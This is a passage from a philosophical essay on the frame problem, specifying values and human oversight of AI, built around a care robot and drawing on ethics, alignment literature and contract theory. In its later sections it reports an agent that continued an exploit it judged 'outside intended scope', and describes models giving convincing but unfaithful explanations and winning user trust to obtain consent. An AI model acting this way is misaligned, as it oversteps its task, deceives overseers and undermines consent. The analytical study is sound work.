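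Dreyfus considers two ways to stop the regress. The first is to find a cue that always means the same thing, as a red spot on a stickleback always signals mating time to another stickleback, but he finds no such cue in human life. The second is for the programmer to write out a hierarchy of contexts by hand. Since any fact may become important in some situation, the programmer would have to make explicit everything that people take for granted.

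The regress does stop for people, who recognise faces all day. According to Dreyfus, this is because we never start from meaningless features but are always already in a situation, which we carry over from the moment before and revise as things happen. The argument therefore counts only against a program that must work out its context from nothing, using explicit rules. A robot that had spent the evening with the resident, and had heard her ask after her friend, could carry a situation forward too.

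Dreyfus presents the regress as an objection to programming a machine with fully formed adult intelligence, and leaves open whether a computer could acquire that intelligence by learning, as a child does. He is less cautious in the book's predictions, where he lists translating natural language and recognising varied and distorted patterns among the tasks for which no kind of program exists or could succeed, and judges further significant progress in AI extremely unlikely. Programs trained on examples now perform both tasks. Nobody wrote the rules these programs use, so their success doesn't refute the objection to handwritten rules, but it shows that a designer can also prepare a machine in advance by training it.

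Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, distinguishes finding what is relevant within a context from recognising that the context has changed, when the range of possible contexts is open-ended. A machine could be good at the first task and bad at the second. The care robot might be fully able to settle a cold resident for the night but fail to detect that the situation had changed and called for something else.

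### Sleeping dogs and good-enough thinking

Drew McDermott, who co-discovered the Yale shooting problem, thought philosophers were asking for too much. Most planning programs follow what he called the sleeping-dog strategy. They update the records that an action is known to affect and leave the rest unchecked. The robot taking a cup from the cupboard would not check for a spoon in it, and would sometimes lose track of one, but people make the same kind of mistake. A novice chess player can see the whole board and still fail to foresee a move's consequences. Economists and psychologists call this bounded rationality, the idea that a reasoner with limited time does well to stop at an answer that is good enough.

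Sperber and Wilson make the same point against Fodor, who held that rational belief takes account of all the relevant evidence available. Suppose you are cooking dinner for your grandmother. You remember that she likes Italian food and complains about always getting kedgeree, so you settle on osso buco, a veal dish. You don't recall that she once said it was impossible to find good veal any more. By Fodor's standard you have been irrational, and so has everyone else who has ever planned a meal. Sperber and Wilson propose instead that people follow whatever line of thought currently promises the most new conclusions for the least effort, and drop it when it yields too little for the effort. They admit that people will therefore abandon some promising lines of thought too early. A thesis on the subject, *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, likewise argues that nobody could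 meet Fodor's standard and that we should replace it with one that somebody could.

Part of this dispute is about whether ordinary thinking resembles science. Steven Pinker objects in *So How Does the Mind Work* that Fodor credits individual common sense with achievements that took the scientific community millennia, which makes the gap between minds and computers look wider than it may be. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* argues that everyday thinking is like scientific inference, but not in precisely the way Fodor claimed.

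Fodor's answer to all appeals to shortcuts was that somebody has to decide where the shortcut stops. To "let sleeping dogs lie", a program must know which facts it can leave alone. It must already have divided the world into situations, and that division depends on a judgement about which facts belong together. A search engine, for example, can find in a fraction of a second every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia remarks, the mystery is how a reasoner could work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to look for.

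Chow accepts part of this answer. Fodor also argued that choosing a shortcut requires another shortcut, and so on without end. Chow replies that a few features of a problem may trigger a shortcut directly, without deliberation, though the shortcut will sometimes fail. But Chow adds that when a program's shortcuts work well, it is because its programmers had already judged what was relevant to its task. Much the same applies to the care robot, because before the vigil its designer had already limited what it considers, as part of the upfront specification.

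To say who is right about human beings, Chow separates six problems that go by the same name. Three of them matter here:

- The computational problem is to keep the amount of information under consideration small. Any crude limit solves it. Someone could decide every question by consulting only the top three items on a grocery list.
- The representational problem is to organise knowledge so that a quick search tends to turn up something useful. Chow compares it to finding a Sherlock Holmes story in a large bookcase, which is easy if somebody has shelved the books by author and hopeless if they are in random order. People solve this problem, and nobody knows how.
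- The epistemological problem is to know what is in fact relevant. Chow argues that nobody solves it. Teams of scientists come closest, over long periods, and they still miss things.

Whether the epistemological problem can be solved depends on how strictly we define it. Chow first defines it as considering mostly what is relevant, which people do tolerably well in familiar surroundings. Chow then shows it to be unsolvable, but only by requiring that nothing relevant go unnoticed. The two standards correspond to the two senses of "control" in step 4. A designer who wants a guarantee that the robot will never overlook a fact that matters is asking for more than a human carer, or the night nurse who supervises the robot, could give. The philosophical arguments do not settle whether the robot could be as dependable as a good carer.

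Dennett suggests that clever people avoid disaster only partly by planning well, and partly by checking their progress as they go. These checks also require judging what is relevant, since a person must recognise an approaching problem as a problem. A supervisor who looks in at midnight and sees a resident in a chair must likewise judge whether this is a problem.

### From facts to norms

The robots in Dennett's story have an undisputed goal, to get the battery without the bomb, and the difficulty is finding the relevant fact. With a goal like comfort, a carer who knew all the facts about the vigil would still have to judge how to respond to them. Spizzirri extends the frame problem to values in this way, and two moral philosophers had earlier based an argument on the frame problem.

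In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Horgan and Timmons take the frame problem as evidence against the common view in cognitive science that thinking consists of processing representations by rules a programmer could write down. Decades of work based on that view have not solved the problem, which suggests to them that human thinking does not work that way. If so, people who are good at moral judgement are not applying a set of exceptionless principles. Horgan and Timmons think this lends some support to the further claim that no such set captures what morality requires.

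The step to the further claim needs support. The principle that we should always do whatever produces the most happiness is a single sentence with no exceptions, yet anybody who tries to apply it faces the frame problem in its most severe form, since any effect of an action, however remote, might make a difference to happiness. The principle may be false, but the difficulty of applying it does not show that it is. How people find the right answer is a separate question from what makes it right. An argument from one to the other needs the premise that what morality requires cannot lie entirely beyond what competent people would recognise. Many philosophers reject that premise for morality as a whole. It is easier to accept for the instruction to keep a resident comfortable, because it is hard to see what would make a reading of the instruction correct if no competent carer would ever agree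 with it.

John McDowell had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He argues that nobody can codify what a virtuous person knows. However carefully someone writes the code, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong even to its author. Aristotle had said that generalizations about how to live hold only for the most part, and McDowell thinks this will always be so. On this view, a kind person's knowledge is an ability to see which feature of a situation matters. McDowell also denies that such a person always weighs competing considerations. Sometimes one consideration silences another, so that the second no longer counts as a reason at all. A kind carer who found the resident with her friend would see a reason to fetch a blanket, but might see no reason to take her back to bed.

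McDowell holds that such cases will "inevitably" turn up. A series of failed drafts does not show this, so the claim depends on the same missing premise as step 3.

### Principles that allow for exceptions

Two philosophers have tried to show that moral principles can survive the exceptions. Richard Holton, in "Principles and Particularisms" (2002), does it by adding one clause to each principle. Applied to the care robot, the reasoning would run:

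1. The resident is cold and aching in a hard chair.
2. If a resident is cold and aching in a hard chair, and that's it, the robot should help her to bed.
3. That's it.
4. So the robot should help her to bed.

"That's it" means roughly that no further fact about the case, together with another true principle, would overturn the verdict. On an ordinary night, all three premises are true. During the vigil, line 3 is false, so the conclusion does not follow, but the principle in line 2 remains true and has no exceptions. Holton's position, the principled particularism described earlier, keeps the idea that reasons are general. The clause does not provide a finite code, and Holton does not say that it does. To apply the principle, a robot has to determine whether line 3 is true. If it cannot, it is in the same position as a robot that assumes, by circumscription, that nothing is abnormal.

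John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) goes further towards a code. Its target is an argument by Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist. Normally, if something looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Suppose you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. Now its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue, and no reason at all to believe it is red. Dancy concludes that a consideration can change sides from one case to the next and that general principles therefore cannot capture how reasons work. Horty reproduces the example with three general rules:

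- d₁: LooksRed(x) → Red(x)
- d₂: LooksRed(x) ∧ Drug → Blue(x)
- d₃: Drug → Out(d₁)

The formula Out(d₁) excludes the default d₁ from consideration. Without the drug, only d₁ applies, and we conclude that the thing is red. With the drug, d₃ excludes d₁, and d₂ leads us to conclude that the thing is not red. The thing's look now counts against its being red instead of for it, exactly as Dancy described, but the rules that produce the change are general. Horty has therefore shown that shifting reasons do not imply the absence of principles. The same device gives McDowell's silencing a formal counterpart, since an excluded default counts for nothing.

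Horty's system also allows defaults that rank other defaults. This would help when one consideration suggests that a cold resident is better off in bed and another that she is better off where she has chosen to sit, because the designer could write a general rule about which takes priority and when. The logic does not establish whether a finite number of such rules would be enough for every case. A particularist can say that rules about exclusion and priority will also have unlisted exceptions, but Horty's result puts the burden on the particularist to produce them.

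### How a rule settles its own application

An older difficulty does not depend on exceptions. The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) presents it as a problem about recognising plants. A rule for recognising them might mention leaves, bark and the colour green. We would then need rules for recognising leaves and bark, and further rules for whatever those rules mentioned. If anyone ever recognises a plant, the process must stop at something the person recognises without a rule. But if we can recognise bark without a rule, there seems to be no reason we could not recognise plants that way in the first place.

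The problem comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in which a teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely replies that this is going on in the same way. The examples so far also fit the rule of adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. The teacher can restate the rule, but the pupil then has to apply the restatement. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not a further interpretation of it, and that this grasp shows in what people who share a training and a practice go on to do. He did not infer that "add 2" has no correct continuation. Saul Kripke later read the passage as a sceptical argument that no fact about a person determines which rule the person means, a reading that McDowell and others rejected.

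"Add 2" is as precise as an instruction can be, so this difficulty affects rules like "never exceed the prescribed dose" as well as broad concepts like comfort. It also affects a supervisor's instructions. Suppose the robot does page the night nurse, who tells it to leave the resident where she is tonight. An hour later the resident falls asleep and begins to slide off the chair. Or her friend dies at four in the morning, and she goes on sitting there. The nurse's instruction, like the designer's, is short and was written without these events in mind. If the nurse instead stops the robot as it reaches for the resident's arm, the robot has one more example, but that example fits many rules. The robot might learn not to move people who are awake, or not to enter that room.

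The argument for oversight therefore cannot rely on the rule-following point without undermining its own conclusion. If words and examples never settle how to apply a goal to a new case, a supervisor's rulings don't settle it either. If a shared practice does settle it, a machine trained into that practice might apply the original goal correctly without supervision. A defender of oversight can fairly say that a ruling leaves less room for misunderstanding than a goal, because it is narrower and concerns a case both parties have in front of them, but this is a difference of degree. The nurse can also rule again when the resident starts to slip.

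If the robot has an off switch that cuts its motors, the nurse can stop it however it interprets the goal. This lets her control what the robot does at that moment, which is less than controlling how it interprets the goal. If she pressed the switch, the resident would stay in her chair but still not have the blanket.

### Human competence

People apply general goals to unforeseen cases all the time, and they do it with finite brains and after a finite upbringing. The nurse who fetches the blanket unprompted, for example, is using what she learned before that night. Listing exceptions is therefore not the only way to apply a goal to unforeseen cases. Dennett makes a related point against those who saw the frame problem as the end of AI. Anyone who wants to explain how people think faces the same problem, and people evidently manage.

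But her employer did not put it there. The employer told her to keep the residents comfortable and relied on the understanding of comfort, friendship and death that she already had. That understanding left more than one course open. Another good nurse might have coaxed the resident into bed for an hour at three in the morning and promised to wake her if anything changed. Both nurses would have understood the instruction and been trying to keep the resident comfortable. An employer who wanted one response and not the other would have had to think of the situation beforehand and say so. Even parents, who share a household with their child for years and have many chances to correct them, cannot settle in advance what the child will later take "be kind" to require.

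## Arguments that a fixed specification of values must fail

An employer who cares how a nurse will handle a vigil has to think through the situation beforehand or be there when it happens. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the same choice for machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warns that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can intervene before it has finished, its users had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

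This treats oversight and specification as substitutes, since we must either be sure the purpose is right or be able to interfere. The argument about goals concludes that we must be able to interfere, with step 3 as the reason for doubting the purpose. But a purpose can be right even if nobody has listed its exceptions, so Wiener's warning does not establish step 4. The ability to interfere is also of little use without information. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could presumably have halted the line at any time, but goes bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

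### Patching a wish

The best-known case against adding exceptions one at a time is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 story. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its user wants to get their elderly mother out of a burning building. The device does not accept English, so the user sets it to favour outcomes in which the mother's body is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user could go on to rule out outcomes in which the walls collapse, leaving no building for her to be inside, and outcomes in which a rescue worker carries out her body after the fire.

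According to Yudkowsky, the user has to keep adding patches because each one records a verdict on a single event and omits the judgement behind it. The wish therefore grows towards a table of verdicts on every possible course of events. For example, the user foresees that the mother would die in the explosion and objects to her death, but forbids the explosion. Forbidding her death would be better, but she might then survive with terrible burns, or be too frightened by the rescue to recover. Whether it is acceptable for the family dog to die in the rescue depends on yet another value.

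This is weaker than step 3, because Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description could capture every judgement a person would make. Those judgements have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them. Yudkowsky claims that this length is enormous and that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". His safe genie already shares all of the wisher's criteria, which would amount to specifying all of them in advance. Oversight also fails in the story. The Outcome Pump has a Regret Button, and its program makes any future in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach it.

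The disasters require a device that searches every physically possible outcome for the one with the highest score. A care robot that chooses among a dozen familiar actions will not cause one. But the point about patches still applies to it. The exception "unless she is at a vigil" records a judgment about one kind of night, but not the reason company mattered more than warmth.

### The specification trap

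Yudkowsky argues that a short specification leaves too much out. Spizzirri argues that even a rich one will fail if it is fixed, for three reasons. The first is David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail what ought to be done, so records of what people chose do not determine what they should have chosen. The second is that if, as Isaiah Berlin held, values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, no single numerical scale can represent them all. The third is that powerful systems change the world their specification was written for. Spizzirri calls this the extended frame problem, and it is the point behind step 1.

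Researchers have partial remedies for each problem, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. Learning values from people's choices works only if those choices converge, and the conflicts between values that Berlin described prevent that. A designer can assign weights to the conflicting values, but can't determine the right weights from data about choices, however much there is. Both the learned values and the weights also eventually go out of date.

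In the version of April 2026, Spizzirri does not object to specification as such, since every working system has objectives and constraints. The objection is to closure, when a specification stops changing, and Spizzirri distinguishes four kinds:

- Parameter closure: the numbers that training adjusted stop changing once the system is in use.
- Objective closure: the reward or target that the system optimises stays the same whatever happens.
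- Oversight closure: people stop monitoring and correcting the system, or do so only as a formality.
- Conceptual closure: the system cannot revise the categories through which it interprets values.

A system counts as closed if it has both objective and conceptual closure, whether or not it is closed in the other two respects. The care robot could therefore still be closed with an attentive nurse beside it all night, if it kept pursuing the same measure of comfort using the same concepts. On this account, the remedy in step 5 is wrong, or at least insufficient.

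Frequent retraining is not enough either. Spizzirri dismissed it as a "moving trap" in an earlier version of the paper. The later version calls it the right direction, but says that current methods only replace one fixed target with a newer one, which the system optimises until the next update. Adjusting the parameters continuously does not help if the target stays fixed. Nor does a model's ability to adapt within a conversation, since the next conversation starts from the same parameters. Spizzirri instead wants machines whose concepts are open to revision as well as their content, but leaves their design to later papers and admits there is force in the objection that "open specification" is so far only a placeholder for a solution.

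Whether snapshots are good enough depends on what can go wrong between them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested learning the specification online from users' feedback, so that a system could not exploit a frozen one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on training throughout deployment to keep a system's error rate from drifting, but acknowledges that this part of its argument fails where even a few errors could cause great harm. Retraining is a reasonable answer to small, recoverable mistakes, but next week's update cannot help the resident if the care robot takes her away from her dying friend tonight.

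### Changed facts and changed concepts

The extended frame problem is supposed to differ from ordinary change because the meaning of a value shifts, and more data in the old vocabulary cannot fix that. Spizzirri gives two examples. In the first, a developer trains a model to be transparent, understood as explaining its reasoning clearly. The model then becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. In the second, an assistant has learned to get users' consent before taking important actions. Users come to trust it, partly because its training favoured winning their trust, and they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Spizzirri says that each concept has "forked", and that the encoding could not register a distinction that did not yet exist.

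But the distinctions did exist. If asked on the first day whether a clear but false account of a decision was transparent, the developer would surely have said no. People gave plausible false accounts of their decisions long before there were computers, and courts have long set aside gifts obtained by abusing a position of trust. In both examples, new circumstances created a mismatch between a concept and the developer's measure of it, which does not show that the concept changed. The mismatch is still a serious problem for a machine trained on the measure, especially since, as Spizzirri notes, the people rating its explanations cannot reliably detect it.

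Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes a case in which only the facts change. An AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. The rule "don't help people make weapons" means the same as before, but it now forbids work it used to permit.

Some changes affect the concept itself. Now that many people use AI to write, one can ask whether a letter of condolence is honest if a program composed it. A designer who wrote "be honest" before such programs existed may have had no view on this for the machine to match, so somebody has to decide. The machines may also change what people value, which Großmann calls performative target shift. Großmann suggests that widespread contact with AI systems might make people more willing to accept machines acting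 on their own. Designers who updated the specification to match this new attitude would be endorsing a change that the machines had caused, and it is not obvious that they should want to.

The claim that the three difficulties form a trap also has limited support. Spizzirri shows that known remedies interfere with one another, but concedes that an undiscovered closed approach might escape the trap, and calls the prediction that none will succeed an empirical wager. Hume's gap also matters less for control than for ethics. The care robot's designer wants the robot to interpret "comfortable" as the designer would. How the designer would interpret it is a matter of fact, and past choices are evidence of it. Whether that interpretation is good is a separate question. Berlin's conflicts affect control, but only where the designer has not decided between, for example, rest and company.

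### Settling a reading without a list

Designers have several ways to avoid both a complete list and the case-by-case rulings that step 4 requires, and each lets them control something different.

With a cautious default, the robot does nothing drastic unless its instructions clearly require it. A default of leaving people where they are would keep the resident in her chair during the vigil, though without a blanket. It would also leave a resident in her chair if she was sitting still because she had had a stroke. The designer limits the harm the robot does by acting, but accepts more harm from inaction. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the timing as a problem of when to stop waiting, because waiting may reveal whether the machine needs help, but an irreversible action may come first. A default that applied only when the robot was in doubt would not cover the vigil,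 because the robot is not in doubt there.

Lawyers have long used rules about how to read other rules, and a designer can likewise prescribe a method of interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses inconsistency, which can arise because a rule is vague or because a well-formed rule is read differently in different contexts. The designer of the care robot could tell it to read each instruction in light of its purpose and, when instructions conflict, to prefer what the resident has chosen. That covers the vigil without mentioning it. The designer decides which question the machine must answer, and may get more consistent answers, but does not decide the answers. The argument in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) about principles in general also applies to principles of interpretation, and "prefer what the resident has chosen"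 again gives the wrong answer for the feverish resident in the cold bath. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) adds that a capable machine may find valid readings that nobody wanted.

Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, has a similar difficulty. Spizzirri points out that a constitution containing both "be helpful" and "be harmless" leaves the conflict between them unresolved. Training produces some weighting of the two, hidden in the model's parameters, and the designer is then relying on a learned concept rather than the text.

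A designer can also rely on one openly, by training the robot on thousands of examples of good care. This training might cover the vigil even if none of the examples did. The designer chooses the examples and can test the result on imagined cases, but has no text to inspect. Nor is the robot guaranteed to act well in cases unlike the examples. Großmann notes that a machine can stay competent in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

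A machine that is uncertain about the goal can ask a human. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises the standard model, the assistance game, in which a human and a robot both score points according to what the human values, but only the human knows what that is, so the robot treats the human's behaviour as evidence. Suppose the robot believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the resident would gain 10 points from being moved to bed and a 20 per cent chance that she would lose 30. Moving her at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the robot first lets a nurse stop it whenever the move would do harm, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. In general, if U is the unknown value of the action, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

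The reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. During the vigil it might put the chance of harm at one in a thousand. Moving her at once is then worth 9.96 and asking is worth 9.99, so the slightest cost of disturbing the nurse tips the balance. Practical systems build in such a cost. One method in *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that ask for help with tasks, has the robot ask when its estimate that it needs to exceeds

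cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake.

If an interruption counts as a loss of 1 and a mistake as a loss of 50, the threshold for asking a person is a 2 per cent chance of a mistake. The designer sets both numbers in advance, and so decides then when a person will have a say. The optimal rule in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also depends on who would answer, because the machine should defer only if the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking is lower than the machine's own expected loss. A robot that can page only a nurse who has never met the resident may do better to decide for itself.

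Assistance games also make strong assumptions about the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states the usual conditions: the human knows the objective, and both players know the robot's initial beliefs about it. But when something unanticipated happens at night, the person answering the page may have no settled view. Spizzirri objects that these games let the robot be unsure which scale of values the human has, but not whether the human has a single scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) responds to this kind of worry by arguing for preferences that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Such preferences model Berlin's conflicts more accurately, but the robot must still choose between outcomes it cannot rank.

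Restricting the domain gives the firmest control. A robot that can bring blankets, adjust the heating and page a nurse, but cannot move anyone, will treat the resident well on the night of the vigil however it interprets comfort. But it also cannot help her out of the bath. Großmann denies that anyone can guarantee good behaviour in open-ended conditions, but accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted ones. Proposals to extend such guarantees combine a model of the world with a specification and a program that checks one against the other. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the model.

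### Understanding a goal and acting on it

Of these methods, the learned concept has changed most since Yudkowsky wrote about wishes. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made much of the old problem look easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had expected. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett was claiming more than that GPT-4 understood human values, since a machine might understand them and keep silent or lie about them. People could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get a usable answer, which Barnett took as progress towards an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about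 those ratings.

Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was getting something as complicated as human judgement into a machine's preferences, and that predicting it had never been the difficulty. A MIRI document that Barnett quotes makes the same distinction by analogy with people, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but do not therefore abhor contraceptives. Another reply was that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Defenders of Barnett answered that a stranger on the telephone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

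Other participants asked how anyone could know that a model merely predicts human preferences and does not share them. One suggested that existing models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the open question is whether they would still do so in new situations and under much stronger optimisation. This framing is better because evidence could settle the question. Großmann cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. One agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", observed that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded that they should continue. This single incident doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs, but it does show that a machine can correctly read the limits of its task and still go beyond them.

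Barnett's function would help the care robot. Before each action, the robot could describe its plan to a language model and ask whether it would keep the resident comfortable. If the description mentioned that she was sitting with a dying friend, the model would very probably advise against moving her. But the robot's own program may not select that fact. If the model has access to the home's records and writes the question itself, the designer depends on its judgment of what is relevant as well as its understanding of comfort. The designer can test both beforehand on invented situations, without knowing which situation will arise.

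### What guides the overseer

Some writers conclude that if designers cannot settle every interpretation of a goal in advance, people must always oversee the system. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) calls human oversight "a permanent structural requirement", on the grounds that a system without it will eventually drift beyond its original design. But the overseer also needs to know when to intervene and by what standard, and the source of that knowledge may also have gaps.

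Wiener described the first half of this problem. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his body. Similarly, people may be able to turn off a fast machine but not know until too late that they should. Automated monitors can help by flagging suspicious behaviour for someone to review, though Großmann notes that this is hard to scale. Großmann also cites a proof that no procedure can decide, for every action of a sufficiently general machine, whether that action will cause harm. The proof rules out a perfect monitor, but it doesn't prevent a nurse from recognising a vigil.

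The standard is harder to supply. If the nursing home gives its nurses written instructions on when to overrule the robot, those instructions are a finite specification and won't cover every case. If it tells them to use their judgement, it is relying on a general concept again. Spizzirri acknowledges that open specification has this problem, because a system whose values keep developing needs monitoring, and the monitoring regime "is a specification that could close". Spizzirri calls this the deepest open question the paper raises, and allows that open specification may be incoherent if no answer exists. The proposal also has a drawback for anyone who wants to control interpretation. Spizzirri says that values that develop through interaction may diverge from human ones in ways that are hard to predict.

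The regress means that oversight cannot guarantee the right reading. Oversight can still be useful because, unlike the designer, the nurse knows what is happening tonight. But a robot with access to the same facts might share that advantage. Oversight would then improve on the robot's own decision only if the nurse judges the facts better, or if somebody has given her the authority to decide. Authority matters most where good carers would disagree, as they might about coaxing the resident into bed at three in the morning.

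## Contract theory: when events cannot be described in advance

Economists and legal scholars have long asked who has the authority to decide when instructions don't cover a situation. The parties to a contract must agree now on what each will do later, in circumstances neither can fully describe. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. It looks complete, but the parties presumably did not mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

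A complete contract would settle what each party does and receives in every possible state of the world. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls a contract incomplete if it depends on the state of the world less fully than the parties might like. Economists usually give three reasons for incompleteness. A court may be unable to verify what happened, the parties may be unable to foresee or describe it, or writing it all down may cost too much. The argument about goals mainly concerns the difficulty of description. Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003), in *Undescribable Contingencies*, illustrate it with US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, who declined to define hard-core pornography in 1964 but wrote "I know it when I see it". The care robot's designer has a similar difficulty with comfort. The designer would know at once what to do if shown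 the vigil, but could not have written it down beforehand.

### Deciding what the contract leaves open

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, shifted attention from the contents of a contract to who may decide whatever it leaves open. They call this power the residual right of control and define the owner of an asset as the party who holds it. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a set number of copies of a book and then learns that a further print run would be profitable. If the contract has no clause about further runs, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more.

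Suppose the extra run would bring in 1,000 and cost 400 to print, a gain of 600. The run will go ahead whoever owns the press, because both sides can profit from agreeing to it. But if the printer owns the press, the publisher has to bargain and gets only 300 if they split the gain equally. A publisher who owns the press keeps the whole 600. Before any of this, the publisher has to decide whether to spend 400 on the advertising that creates the demand, and will do so only if it expects to gain 600 rather than 300. On the other hand, a printer who has sold the press has less reason to maintain it. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the party whose earlier efforts would suffer most without it.

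Residual control is the closest economic counterpart of ongoing oversight. A nursing home that lets its night nurse overrule the care robot gives her the right to decide what the comfort goal leaves open. According to the theory, somebody or something always holds this right, so if the designer does not assign it to anyone, the robot will decide by acting.

However, Grossman and Hart assume that once the state of the world is known, the few choices that matter become clear and the parties can negotiate over them at no cost. This is reasonable for a publisher, who will notice unexpected demand because it is profitable, but the nurse may not notice on the night of the vigil that there is anything to decide.

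Control has drawbacks even when the person who holds it is well informed. Grossman and Hart point out that an owner cannot promise to intervene only when it would help, because residual rights are by definition the ones that nobody has spelled out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a related model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. An employee who expects a well-informed manager to overrule them has less reason to find things out, so the manager may do better by remaining uninformed. A robot would respond like this only if it had to give something up to gather information and had something to lose from being overruled. The distinction between formal and real authority applies more widely. For example, a nurse who has an override button but does not know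 about the dying friend has only formal authority.

### When finite clauses are nearly good enough

Grossman and Hart assume that the parties cannot describe the relevant choices in advance. In *Incomplete written contracts*, Anderlini and Felli (1994) asked whether having to write a contract down is enough to make it incomplete. They required a contract to be an algorithm that computes what should happen from a description of the state of the world, and found that this requirement alone does not make contracts incomplete.

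To see why, suppose an endless list of yes-or-no questions describes each state of the world completely, but a contract can use only finitely many of the answers. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no turns the answers into the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Suppose every such number is equally likely, and the ideal contract requires a payment whenever the number is below one third, which is 0.010101... in binary. No finite set of answers settles every case, because a state may match the digits of one third in every answer the contract uses. But a clause that uses the first *n* answers can be wrong only about states that match all *n* of those digits, and their probability is 2⁻ⁿ. The clause is therefore wrong in at most 1 in 1,024 cases with ten questions, and in less than one in a million with twenty.

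The general proof follows the same idea. The parties can calculate a contract's average value to them only if that value is a function they can integrate, and any such function can be approximated by one that takes finitely many values on describable sets of states. If small changes in what the contract delivers make only small differences to the parties, they lose almost nothing by keeping the contract finite.

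This weakens the argument about goals at a different point than the observation that a short phrase can cover infinitely many cases does. Here the text does leave out infinitely many exceptions, so step 3 is true. But the exceptions are together so improbable that leaving them out has a negligible effect on average.

An average is less reassuring to the resident, because a robot could be right on 999 nights in 1,000 and still be wrong at every vigil. The theorem also doesn't imply that anyone can find a good finite contract or that writing it would be practical. A contract that depends on thirty yes-or-no questions may need a separate verdict for each of more than a billion combinations of answers. Anderlini and Felli found that contracts do become incomplete if the parties' method of choosing one must also be an algorithm, and *Bounded Rationality and Incomplete Contracts* (2000) reaches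 the same result by counting the cost of complexity. *Describability and agency problems* (Anderlini and Felli, 1998) adds that a written contract may leave out an agent's actions, even when a court could observe them, if preferences and the effects of actions change in sudden jumps.

### An event that no clause helps to predict

Al-Najjar and colleagues looked for the opposite case, in which finite clauses do not help at all. In a simplified version of their model, the first of two people receives a prize of 100 if an event Z happens, and otherwise the second does. Both dislike risk, so they want to agree beforehand that the winner will compensate the loser. As before, an endless list of features describes each state of the world, and the contract can refer to only finitely many of them. Both people know how likely Z is and what will follow from it.

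Let μ stand for probability and let A be any event of positive probability that a finite clause can describe. The authors prove that there can be an event Z, neither certain nor impossible, such that

μ(Z | A) = μ(Z) for every such A.

Learning that A has happened never changes the probability of Z. Suppose that probability is one half, and the contract makes the second person pay the first whenever A happens. Given A, each person is still equally likely to have the prize, so the payment is as likely to go from the loser to the winner as from the winner to the loser, and it only adds risk. The same is true of every other clause, so the best finite contract is to have no contract.

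It is possible to construct such an event explicitly. Number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let Z contain the odd-numbered ones. The first two features of the first eight states are:

| | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Z? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
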